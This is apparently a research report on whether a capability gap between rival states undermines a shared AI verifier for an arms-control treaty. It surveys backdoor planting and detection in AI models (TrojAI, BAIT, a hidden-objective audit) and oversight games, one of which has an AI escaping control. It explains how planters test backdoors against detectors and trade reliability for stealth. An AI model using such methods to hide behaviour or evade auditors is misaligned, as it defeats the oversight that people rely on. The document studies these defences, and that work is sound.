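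For linear functions, cleaning takes much less data than learning from scratch. Learning a linear function with *n* inputs takes a number of examples proportional to *n*, while the basic cleaning procedure needs no labelled examples and a number of queries that doesn't depend on *n*. However, errors can grow by a factor proportional to *n* during cleaning.

A shared verifier has to judge whether a set of code and logs shows a disguised training run, and that judgement has no such known structure. The method would suit adding up the computation that each chip reports, which is a linear function, but the states don't need a model for that. The states would also need correctly labelled examples to check the verifier's average accuracy, and real records of disguised violations will be scarce.

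Even where the method works, it guarantees only that the planter had no influence on the answer, not that the answer is right. That would still be valuable in a treaty, because B could treat a wrong verdict as an honest mistake.

Methods designed for language models don't yet offer this. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes a backdoor by editing the weights, but it assumes the defender has already identified the trigger, which is the hard part for B.

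### Checking one input at a time

A defender could also leave the backdoor in place and try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a clean model and the distribution of ordinary inputs. An input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker builds a second model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean one on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

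With unlimited computation, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is by the largest number of inputs its models can label in every possible combination. The defender trains several fresh models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. These inputs probably won't include the trigger because it is so rare, so the fresh models tend to give the clean answer to the suspicious input. If most of them disagree with the suspect model on that input, the defender flags it.

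With realistic computing power, the defence still works for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, it fails for the class of all circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient defence of this kind can work for all large networks, though one might work for those that ordinary training produces.

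In a treaty, this check could run inside the sealed computer, next to the verifier, so B wouldn't have to see A's records. But the trigger in the game is random. Christiano and colleagues note that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. A does choose it for a clearing backdoor, though the assumption of a random trigger is closer to the truth for an accusing one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker pick the input, but their defence relies on the structure of the task instead. Neither defence covers a state that chooses the records it submits when the task is as complicated as judging compliance.

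The impossibility proof by Christiano and colleagues assumes that the defender sees only the finished model. A defender who also had the secret values used to build it could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues think that access to the whole training process might make defence feasible in other cases too. To get that access, B would have to be present while the verifier was being trained, rather than inspect it afterwards.

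## How often do auditors find hidden behaviour, and what does a capability gap change?

Auditors found most of the planted backdoors in some experiments and did little better than guessing in others. They did best when they had the model's weights and had already seen other examples of the planter's work. B might get the weights from A, but it would not get the examples. There is less evidence on the effect of a capability gap itself, and it comes from games between language models, not from audits of real models.

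### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began testing backdoor detection in 2020 through a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers at NIST and its partner laboratories trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Research teams from universities and companies then wrote programs that took a model's weights and returned the probability that the model had a backdoor. The programs ran on the testers' computers with no internet connection, so the teams could not inspect a suspicious model by hand.

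The main score, AUC, is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of having a backdoor than it gives a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1.

The teams settled on two general methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works well on small models when the auditor has other models to compare them with, but it becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would make the model misbehave. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method.

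With trigger inversion, the best programs scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the image classifiers of 2020 and early 2021. On text models, such as those that judged whether a review was positive, the best scores were between 0.92 and 0.95.

Some rounds used models with a job close to a shared verifier's, which was to sort files or network traffic into harmless and malicious. The backdoor was meant to get malicious items past them. One team's trigger inversion scored 0.99 on models that checked Android apps but only 0.71 on models that checked network traffic. All of these networks were small, so size alone doesn't explain why some backdoors are hard to find.

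### Large language models

TrojAI first ran backdoor detection rounds on large language models in 2024. In the April round, programs from four teams perfectly separated the clean models from the backdoored ones, but the test had only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a method that misses a third of all backdoors would still have a 9% chance of catching all six. The October round had 136 test models, and the submitted programs scored below 0.6.

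BAIT, one of the winning methods in April, came from a team led by Purdue University. The testers had trained each backdoored model to produce a fixed piece of text whenever the trigger appeared. As a side effect of this training, once the model has produced the first word of the text, the remaining words become unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT can therefore search for the text without knowing the trigger. It tries every word in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for a chain of near-certain continuations.

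The Purdue team also tested BAIT on a larger set of 125 language models. BAIT scored 0.98, while older methods averaged 0.61. The team had planted the backdoors in most of these models itself, so this was a weaker test than one in which an independent group planted them.

BAIT would probably do little against a clearing backdoor, because there would be no unusual sentence to find. The planted output would be the single word "compliant", which an honest verifier also produces all the time.

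Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about finding hidden behaviour in language models in general. They write that traditional detection methods become "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can depend on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. The largest models in the programme had nine billion parameters, and a shared verifier would probably be much bigger.

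The testers made all the language models in these rounds by fine-tuning existing ones, or training them a little further. Reese and colleagues found that this makes detection significantly easier, because an auditor who has the original can examine what changed. B might lack this advantage, because if A trained a verifier from scratch, B would have no original to compare it with.

### What a score means for a clean audit

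B needs to know the detection probability, which depends on both the AUC and how many false alarms B will accept. The table below converts four TrojAI results into detection probabilities. It assumes B accepts a 5% false alarm rate and that the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. The last column shows the probability of a backdoor after a clean audit if B estimated it at 20% beforehand.

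| Models under audit | AUC | Detection probability | Chance of a backdoor after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, October 2024 | below 0.60 | below 10% | above 19% |
| Network-traffic classifiers | 0.71 | 19% | 17% |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.93 | 67% | 8% |
| 125 language models audited with BAIT | 0.98 | 90% | 3% |

These figures are rough because the real curves may have other shapes, but they show that a program with a respectable AUC can still leave B with serious doubt. At this rate of false alarms, a program with an AUC of 0.93 would miss about a third of backdoors. A clean result from the October 2024 programs would give B almost no evidence against a backdoor.

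### What the auditors knew beforehand

Even these figures probably overstate how well B would do, because the TrojAI teams knew a lot about the planter. In each round, the testers gave them labelled examples of clean and backdoored models, made in much the same way as the models in the test. The teams received 1,000 examples in the first image round. The testers later cut the number to make the exercise more realistic, and provided 12 and 11 in the two language-model rounds.

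B can practise on models it has backdoored itself, but those backdoors will reflect B's ideas about how to hide something, which may differ from A's. Detection programs often performed poorly after this kind of change. When the testers ran programs from one image round on the models of another, many did poorly, although one team's programs transferred better with each round. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams substantially reworked them. More encouragingly for B, most teams adapted their methods to work with few or no backdoored examples.

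A planter can also test backdoors against the auditor's tools before using them. While preparing the Android round, the testers ran existing detection methods on their own backdoors. The best method had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. A's engineers could likewise test backdoors against every published detector and keep the one that was hardest to detect. A team later scored 0.99 on the finished round, so a new detector can do much better than the ones the planter tested against, though that team had 120 labelled models to learn from.

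A capability gap probably weakens an audit mainly by letting a party with more experience planting backdoors test them against better detectors.

B could make up for some of this by using several independent groups of auditors. In each of the first eleven TrojAI rounds, the testers combined the best program from each team, and the combination beat the best single program in ten of them. But the testers needed labelled models to work out how much weight to give each program, and B would have to supply its own.

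If B found an input that fooled the verifier, it would have good reason to reject the model but no proof that A had planted anything. Clean models often have accidental weaknesses that resemble backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to recognize the grass instead of the cow, and anyone who notices can exploit this. Such weaknesses caused false alarms throughout the programme.

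### Backdoors that work only some of the time

For most of TrojAI, the testers used only backdoors that worked reliably. In the April 2024 round, each trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the teams' programs on models they had excluded because the backdoors were less reliable. This made little difference on models that answered questions about a text, where the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. It mattered much more on the language models, where the four programs that had been perfect in April gave very uneven results on a set that included 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

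A planter might therefore accept a less reliable backdoor in order to hide it better. For a clearing backdoor, this has a cost. If the trigger clears only a fraction *r* of the incriminating records that contain it, the earlier formula for the chance of catching at least one violation becomes

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*n*.

If 1% of records show a violation (*p*), 300 random checks (*n*) have a 95% chance of finding at least one when there is no backdoor. That chance falls to 78% if the backdoor's trigger works half the time, and to 26% if it works nine times in ten. To be safe from repeated checks, A would need a very reliable backdoor.

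But this assumes A can't tell in advance which records will pass. If A has a copy of the weights, it can run each record privately and rewrite the ones that fail. An unreliable backdoor would then only mean some extra work for A. An accusing backdoor doesn't need to be reliable, since a single false accusation may be enough.

### Weights, training data and queries

An experiment at Anthropic gives some evidence that auditors' access to a model affects whether they find hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal. The model tried to do whatever it believed the automated scoring in its training would reward, even where users would not want it. Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing what the goal was. The three teams with access to the model's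 weights and training data all found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

This fits the general expectation that black-box audits are weaker, but one team is too few to show how much weaker. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data. They studied the model's internal activity, tested it with unusual prompts and searched the data, so their success doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. That matters for B, because A could hand over the weights and keep the data. The hidden goal was also easier to notice than a good backdoor would be, because it affected the model's behaviour in many ordinary conversations.

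TrojAI's results suggest that the weights are most useful to someone who already has examples of the trigger. Reese and colleagues fed backdoored language models text with and without the trigger and recorded the models' internal activity. They tested whether a linear probe, a very simple classifier, could detect from this activity when the backdoor was active. For the median backdoor, the best probe had an AUC of 0.993. The signal was usually clear after about four of the model's 32 layers.

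So the backdoor left a strong trace inside the model, but the probes could find it only because the researchers knew the trigger and could provide labelled examples. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool designed to separate a model's activity into distinct concepts without labelled examples. In a small question-answering model, they could not find a concept that corresponded to the backdoor, even though they knew the trigger word.

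### Ratings for attackers and guards

These experiments did not systematically vary the skill of the planter and the auditor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with AI models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. To study how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, they had language models play against each other in games where an attacker tries to get away with something and a guard tries to stop it.

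The games produce ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Every model gets two ratings in each game, one as an attacker and one as a guard. The chance that the guard wins is

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((attacker − guard)/400)),

where "attacker" and "guard" stand for the two ratings. If the ratings are equal, the guard wins 50% of the time. If the attacker is 200 points ahead, the guard wins 24% of the time, and at 400 points it wins 9%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every rating would change nothing.

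Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with each model's general capability. For the latter they used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, which also produces Elo ratings. They proposed that a model's game rating *E* depends on its general rating *g* in three stages:

- *E* = *E*₁ if *g* is at or below a threshold *g*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and a higher threshold *g*₂
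- *E* = *E*₂ if *g* is at or above *g*₂

Below *g*₁ the model is too weak to play properly, so small improvements don't help. Between the thresholds, each extra point of general capability adds α points in the game. Above *g*₂ the model plays as well as the game allows. Tests on a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy showed roughly this pattern, with no further gains once models were good enough to find the strategy.

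The effect of a capability gap therefore depends on where the two sides' general capabilities fall relative to the thresholds. If both were above the upper threshold for auditing and hiding, A's lead would give it no advantage over B. If both were between the lower and upper thresholds, the effect would depend on how steeply performance rises with general capability for attackers and for guards. Nobody has shown where the thresholds lie for audits of model weights, or whether there are any.

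### The four games

In Mafia, a party game, one attacker hides among five guards, who try to identify it through discussion and vote it out. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a guard acts as judge. In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a malicious change in a program, and the guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape human control, a second system tries to stop it, and another model narrates what happens.

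The table shows how attackers and guards changed as general capability rose. The last column gives an estimate, calculated from the fitted lines, of how often a guard would succeed against an attacker 400 points above it in general capability. The estimate assumes the guard can work through a chain of increasingly capable models, as explained below.

| Game | Attackers | Guards | Estimated success of guards |
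|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improve | Improve faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Stay about the same | Improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improve | Improve more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stay about the same | Improve | 9.4% |

The starting level matters as well as the rate of improvement. In Wargames, greater capability helped guards and did little for attackers, but guards still have the lowest estimated success because attackers started with such a large advantage.

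The 51.7% result for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It looks much better beside the results of the other games only because a guard that acted at random in those games would almost never win. The more useful finding is that better debaters gained no advantage over the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because each debater faces an opponent who can expose its mistakes. A state in B's position would benefit from that only if someone about as able as A's experts argued against them.

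### The Backdoor Code game

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to an audit. Engels and colleagues started with 225 short programs written to solve competition problems. The attacker proposed five ideas for a backdoor, chose the most promising, changed the program and named an input that would trigger the backdoor. The altered program had to pass its original tests but give a wrong answer on the chosen input, and the attacker had up to five attempts to achieve this. If the backdoor worked, the guard read the code with all comments removed and judged five times whether it contained a backdoor, with the majority judgement taken as the verdict.

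Even the strongest attackers won only slightly more than half of their games against the weakest guards. But attackers gained much more from general capability than guards did, which seems bad for a state with weaker models.

This is less worrying because stronger attackers did better only by producing working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past the guard.

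The second result is more relevant to A and B, because A would test a backdoor before handing over the verifier and would not submit one that failed. Guards in the game won partly because some backdoors were broken, and B would not have that advantage. But if the same pattern held for audits of models, A's general lead would not make its working backdoors harder to spot. B would also lose little by using a weaker model to read the code, since stronger guards were only slightly better than weaker ones.

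There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern would hold. The attackers were general-purpose chat models following a short set of instructions, and Engels and colleagues say that many of their backdoors would be obvious to a person. A's engineers could spend months on a single backdoor and test it against every detector they have. The game also scored guards only on programs that an attacker had tried to alter. A guard could therefore get a perfect record by flagging everything, but an auditor who rejected every verifier would be useless.

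### Oversight in several steps

The 10.0% estimate for Backdoor Code is the chance of success in what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next, until the chain reaches the most capable model. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. The estimate can therefore be low even though, in a different exercise, strong attackers rarely beat weak guards more than half the time.

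Dividing a large gap into smaller ones can help or hurt. Let *G* be the gap in general capability between the first guard and the final attacker, and *D* the final attacker's lead over that guard in game rating. If attackers and guards gain one game point for each point of general capability, the chance of success with *n* equal steps is

(1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400))^(−*n*).

If *G* is 400 and *D* is 0, the game favours guards enough to cancel the attacker's general advantage. One step then succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps succeed 58% of the time. If *D* is also 400, the game favours neither side, and the success rates fall to 9% for one step and 6% for two. Extra steps help when guards have an advantage over attackers of equal general capability.

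For Backdoor Code, Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured and chose the best number of steps for each gap. They could always choose a single step, so the need to win several times in a row can't explain the low success rate of 10.0%. A guard would have the same success rate in a single contest against an attacker rated about 380 points higher in the game.

The main explanation is extrapolation. The models in the experiment had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points. Engels and colleagues reached a gap of 400 by extending the fitted lines past the strongest model they tested. Because the attackers' line rises faster than the guards' line, the guards appear to do worse the further the lines are extended.

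The extended line is probably too steep. Attackers improved because more of their backdoors worked, and that improvement must stop once nearly all of them work. Engels and colleagues assumed no such ceiling when they calculated the 10.0%. Guards should do better than the estimate if stronger attackers still hide their backdoors no better than weaker ones. If models beyond the tested range learn to hide backdoors better, the estimate could be about right or even too high, and the data can't show which will happen.

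Nested oversight is also hard for B in practice, because the chain needs a trusted model at every level between B's own best model and the most capable one. B would have to get any model stronger than its own best from someone else, most likely A.

### From ratings to rival states

The strongest model in these games was a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025, which is far behind the models that A and B could use in late 2026. Newer models write and read code better, but they would help both sides, and a study of older models can't show which side would gain more.

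The backdoors were also in short programs that people can read. Finding them is weak evidence that an auditor could find a backdoor in billions of weights, where there is no odd line of code to spot. The cryptographic proofs show that in some cases no efficient test can find such a backdoor.

Putting the measured national gap into the Elo formula would not give a valid estimate of B's chance of catching A. A seven-month lag does not correspond to a fixed number of Elo points, because models improve at different speeds in different periods and on different tasks. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which answers people like, and Engels and colleagues call them an imperfect measure of general capability.

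CAISI's scale is also based on odds, which makes the arithmetic of converting it to Elo easier. The 460 points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 mean that GPT-5.5 has about 12 times better odds of solving a task, a factor that corresponds to about 440 Elo points. But the Elo odds in these games are of a guard catching an attacker, not of a model solving a task. Neither CAISI nor Engels and colleagues measured how often one country's experts would find a backdoor that the other country's experts had planted.

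## Does a capability gap make agreement on a shared verifier unstable?

A capability gap can make agreement unstable, because B has reason to refuse even a sound verifier if B's experts would probably miss a backdoor. The underlying problem is B's low chance of finding a backdoor, which can also arise without a gap. Two equally skilled states that were good at hiding backdoors and bad at finding them would each refuse a verifier built by the other. A small model of the two states' choices, with illustrative numbers, shows how good B's auditors need to be.

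### B's choice after a clean audit

Suppose A supplies the verifier, and B thinks there is a 30% chance that A planted a backdoor. Call this chance *p* and B's detection probability *d*, and assume that B's auditors never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a backdoor is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

If *d* is 0.9, the chance falls from 30% to about 4%. If *d* is 0.1, it falls only to 28%, so B has learned almost nothing from the audit.

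Whether B should accept depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a backdoored verifier would harm B ten times as much as a sound one would benefit it, because B would keep the agreement while A secretly broke it. B then expects to benefit only if the chance of a backdoor is below one in eleven, or about 9%. To lower that chance from 30% to below 9%, B needs a *d* of at least about 0.77.

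More generally, if the harm to B from a backdoored verifier is *L* times the benefit from a sound one, the lowest acceptable *d* is 1 − (1 − *p*)/(*pL*). The table gives this minimum for several values of *p* and *L*.

| B's suspicion before the audit (*p*) | Loss is 3 times the gain | Loss is 10 times the gain | Loss is 30 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no audit needed | 0.10 | 0.70 |
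| 30% | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The detection probabilities estimated earlier from published experiments ranged from below 10% to 90%. Only the highest would satisfy B if it had a 30% suspicion and faced a tenfold loss.

B is also unsure of its own *d*, but only its average affects the result of this calculation. If B thinks its auditors are equally likely to have a *d* of 0.9 or 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the chance of a backdoor after a clean audit is 18%. B should refuse, even though its auditors have a 50% chance of being good enough.

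### A's choice to plant a backdoor

The calculation so far treats B's suspicion as fixed, but A decides whether to plant a backdoor with B's auditors in mind. Let *G* be what A gains from a backdoor that B misses, and *C* what it costs A to be caught. A plants one when

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dC*,

which is the same as *d* being less than *G*/(*G* + *C*). If *G* and *C* are equal, a *d* of 0.6 is enough to deter A. B could then accept the verifier, although a *d* of 0.6 would not be enough if its suspicion stayed at 30%. At a *d* of 0.1, the cost of being caught would have to be nine times the gain.

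*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development between a leading state and a follower. In the main example, each state gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it secretly breaks the pause and the other side doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. Successful cheating gains a state 0.7 and being caught loses it 1.5, so a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan notes that a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time at that detection rate.

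Gan also assumes that when monitoring finds something, the finding is true and both states learn of it. A clearing backdoor would break that assumption. Ordinary monitoring deters cheating because the cheater can't tell whether it will be caught. If A's backdoor has passed the audit, A knows that the verifier will clear its violations. The verifier then doesn't deter A, so the risk of the backdoor being detected has to deter A earlier, when it is deciding whether to plant it.

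B can't observe *G* or *C*. The gain could be very large. Scher and Thiergart plan for states that may spend billions of dollars on subverting verification. The loss from being caught may be small, because A could claim that the backdoor was an accidental weakness. B's initial 30% is best understood as its estimate of the chance that its audit would not deter A.

### Why an honest A also loses

In 100 hypothetical cases that look the same to B, A is honest in 70 and has planted a backdoor in 30. If *d* is 0.1, B catches three of the backdoors and gets 97 clean audits, 27 of them wrong. If B accepted all 97 verifiers, it would gain 70 units from the honest cases and lose 270 from the missed backdoors. B does better by refusing them all, which also prevents agreement in the 70 honest cases. If *d* is 0.9, only three backdoors get through, and B gains 40 units overall by accepting every verifier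 with a clean audit.

An honest A therefore has an interest in making B a better auditor, but it may still hesitate to help. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that a leading state may avoid cooperation that would help its rival catch up, and that joint work can create openings for backdoors. They nevertheless consider verification research one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on. B would also worry that A might teach it to find every kind of backdoor except the one A had used.

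A promise that the model is clean would not help, since a dishonest A could make the same promise just as easily. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a leading state tries to convince a rival that it won't abuse a decisive advantage, so that the rival doesn't attack first out of fear. In that game, the signal a state sends affects what it would later gain by abusing its advantage. For A, the equivalent would be a step that makes a backdoor less useful or more likely to be found, because a dishonest state would lose more from it than an honest one.

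### The two conditions for arms control

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms control deal has to satisfy two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter the host from cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the inspector would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement). If no level of monitoring satisfies both, the states cannot reach a deal.

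Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the host has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*W* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, *k* is its cost, and *W* is how much better off a newly armed host is than a punished one. τ is the chance that the inspector detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus created by the deal, which the inspector can offer the host as a reward and withdraw if cheating is discovered.

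With made-up values of 2 for *S*, 10 for *W* and 0.2 for *k*, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the required τ from about 0.33 to about 0.88. In this model, monitoring has to be much better when the host can arm quickly, though it never has to be perfect.

Iraq in the 1990s shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of Saddam Hussein's personal security office, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors saw. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Like B in the model, they could not distinguish a state that was cheating from one that behaved the same way for another reason.

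Coe and Vaynman consider a human version of a shared verifier, a third-party monitor that reports only whether the host is complying. They write that it would remove this conflict in principle, but that both states must trust it. One state may fear that the monitor is biased and will hide evidence of cheating. The other may fear that its adversary will infiltrate the monitor to steal secrets, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. In an AI verifier, the first fear corresponds to a clearing backdoor and the second to a leaking backdoor.

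For B, the capability gap mainly threatens the transparency requirement, because an information barrier limits leaks but can't stop a false "compliant".

Coe and Vaynman's main model assumes monitoring produces no false accusations. They say a modest rate of false accusations would not change their results much, but a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain because even a compliant host may be punished. A backdoor that produces false accusations would let A raise that rate on purpose.

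### Better monitoring and better spying

A more capable verifier can make the host more reluctant to accept it. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that a new monitoring technology helps arms control only if it doesn't increase the host's fear of espionage too much. That depends partly on what she calls demonstrable control, or whether the host can confirm what a tool collects. She rates AI poorly on this measure, because states keep their algorithms secret and even a neural network's builders can't fully explain its results. An old camera may be better than an advanced AI tool, because both sides know what it can record.

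Vaynman was mainly considering AI that helps one state analyse what it collects, and a sealed verifier with a one-bit answer gives the inspector far less to analyse. But she also writes that there may be no way to convince another country that an American AI tool is limited in a particular way, and this doubt still applies to the model inside the verifier. So if A offers its most advanced model, that may be the one B is least able to check. A simpler model would be easier to audit but would miss more violations.

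Her argument also suggests that one state needs the verifier more than the other. AI can help a state find missile launchers or construction sites in satellite images without the other side's consent. If A is better at this, it can learn more about B from outside than B can about A. B then depends more on the verifier but is less able to check it.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how better analysis can set off a cycle. The host fears what a rival's AI could infer from its data, so it provides less. The inspector then has more doubt and asks for more access, which makes the host more fearful. He concludes that a stronger monitor can therefore leave less room for agreement. A shared verifier would weaken the cycle if the host believed the verifier kept no data, but Daley considers it unproven that monitoring of AI computation can separate the compliance signal from other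 secrets when the adversary is a state.

### A leader that expects to stay ahead

B's doubts matter only if A wants an agreement. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. If neither expects a lead to last, both may value the warning. If the leader expects a lasting and decisive advantage, it has no incentive to join, because the deal would only weaken that advantage.

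An offer from a leader with no obvious reason to accept limits should also make B more suspicious. Suppose half of the honest states in the earlier example expect a lasting lead and stay out, while every dishonest state makes an offer because it plans to cheat. B then receives 35 honest offers and 30 dishonest ones, so its initial suspicion should rise from 30% to 46%, and the *d* it needs rises from 0.77 to 0.88.

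Daley's conclusion depends on what a leader expects to gain by winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. On that view, each state prefers mutual restraint and would break an agreement only if it believed the other was doing so. *G* would then be small or even negative, and verification would only have to keep each state sufficiently confident, rather than certain, that the other was complying. But *G* depends on what A's government believes. If it expected to win the race safely, *G* would be large even if that expectation was wrong.

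### Later discovery and other intelligence

A backdoor that passes the first audit may still be discovered later. A 10% chance of discovery each year gives a 65% chance over ten years. If the first audit has a *d* of only 0.1, the overall chance of detection is about 69%. The loss from being caught then needs to be only about half of A's gain to deter A, compared with nine times the gain for the first audit alone.

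A cryptographic backdoor can be hidden from every efficient test, but anyone who helped plant it could still reveal it by defecting or talking to a journalist.

The 65% figure is too optimistic if some backdoors are much harder to discover than others. Suppose half have a 20% chance of discovery each year and the other half have no chance. The average in the first year is still 10%, but after ten years B would discover only 45% of them.

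If A needs only two years to get what it wants, the possibility of later discovery raises the overall chance of detection from 10% to just 27%. Even when the prospect of discovery deters A, discovery may come too late to protect B. Daley observes that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

Other sources of intelligence can reduce B's loss from a bad verifier by revealing A's violations. If they cut the loss from ten times the gain to five, the *d* that B needs falls from 0.77 to 0.53. If the loss is below about 2.3 times the gain, B could accept the verifier without any audit. Baker and colleagues recommend combining several monitoring methods so that each covers weak points in the others.

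How much this helps depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman explain that the great powers could limit large warships between the world wars without inspections because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, partly because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production. A new data centre is also slow to build and easy to spot, but activity inside a known one is much harder to see from outside. B needs the verifier to check exactly that activity, so other intelligence will often help least there.

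*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification can make an AI agreement more stable by making it harder for a state that breaks the agreement to build a large lead. That would lower A's gain from a backdoor. But the argument holds only if nobody has compromised the verification mechanisms, so it can't settle whether B should trust the verifier.

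### How much doubt is acceptable

B cannot determine by calculation how much risk to accept. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. He describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

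The earlier table involves the same choice. An official in B who puts the chance of a backdoor at 10% and the loss at three times the gain would accept the verifier without an audit. A colleague who puts the chance at 50% and the loss at thirty times the gain would require a *d* of 0.97, even if the two agreed completely about how good B's auditors are.

Some limits on AI, such as those on very large training runs, are easier to verify than others because violations leave much more physical evidence. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, an American commentary, claims that any AI research programme that complies with a treaty is indistinguishable from one that doesn't. If that were right, *d* would be close to zero for any method. The commentary also warns that hidden cheating would leave the honest party constrained while the cheater gained an edge.

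Opponents can also use real technical results to raise the standard for verification. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that an explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. This was true, but Daley notes that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a shared verifier could similarly cite the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, although those proofs don't cover ordinary large language models whose weights an auditor can examine.

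States have sometimes accepted verification that they knew had gaps. In the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman report that American negotiators knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under the narrower plan but judged the plan good enough.

### Symmetry in past treaties

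*Trust but Quantify*, a comparison of 31 past arms control agreements by Miars, Riley and colleagues, suggests that strong verification depends on the two sides being roughly equal. It scores the strength of each agreement's verification from 0 to 100, based on six features that include the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically.

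| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| JCPOA, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions. Miars and colleagues attribute the top four scores to "political symmetry". They write that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal incentive and capability to demand strict verification in many of their agreements.

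The scores don't establish this, because none of the six features measures symmetry. The top three agreements were all between Washington and Moscow and mostly concerned missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than biological agents. Their high scores could come from the type of weapon or from having only two main parties. The fourth agreement fits the explanation poorly, because it put Iran on one side and six much stronger powers on the other.

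The sample is another weakness. The 31 agreements are a subset of the 128 in Uppsala University's database, and the comparison leaves out failed negotiations, so it can't show whether unequal states more often fail to agree. The ranking also depends on weights that Miars and colleagues chose, though they built a tool that lets users change them.

Most importantly for A and B, the score measures the inspection rights in a treaty, not whether each side could check the other's equipment. The superpowers also differed in openness, and this inequality increased the demand for verification. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage to the closed Soviet Union, which led it to favour inspections.

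### When the gap changes

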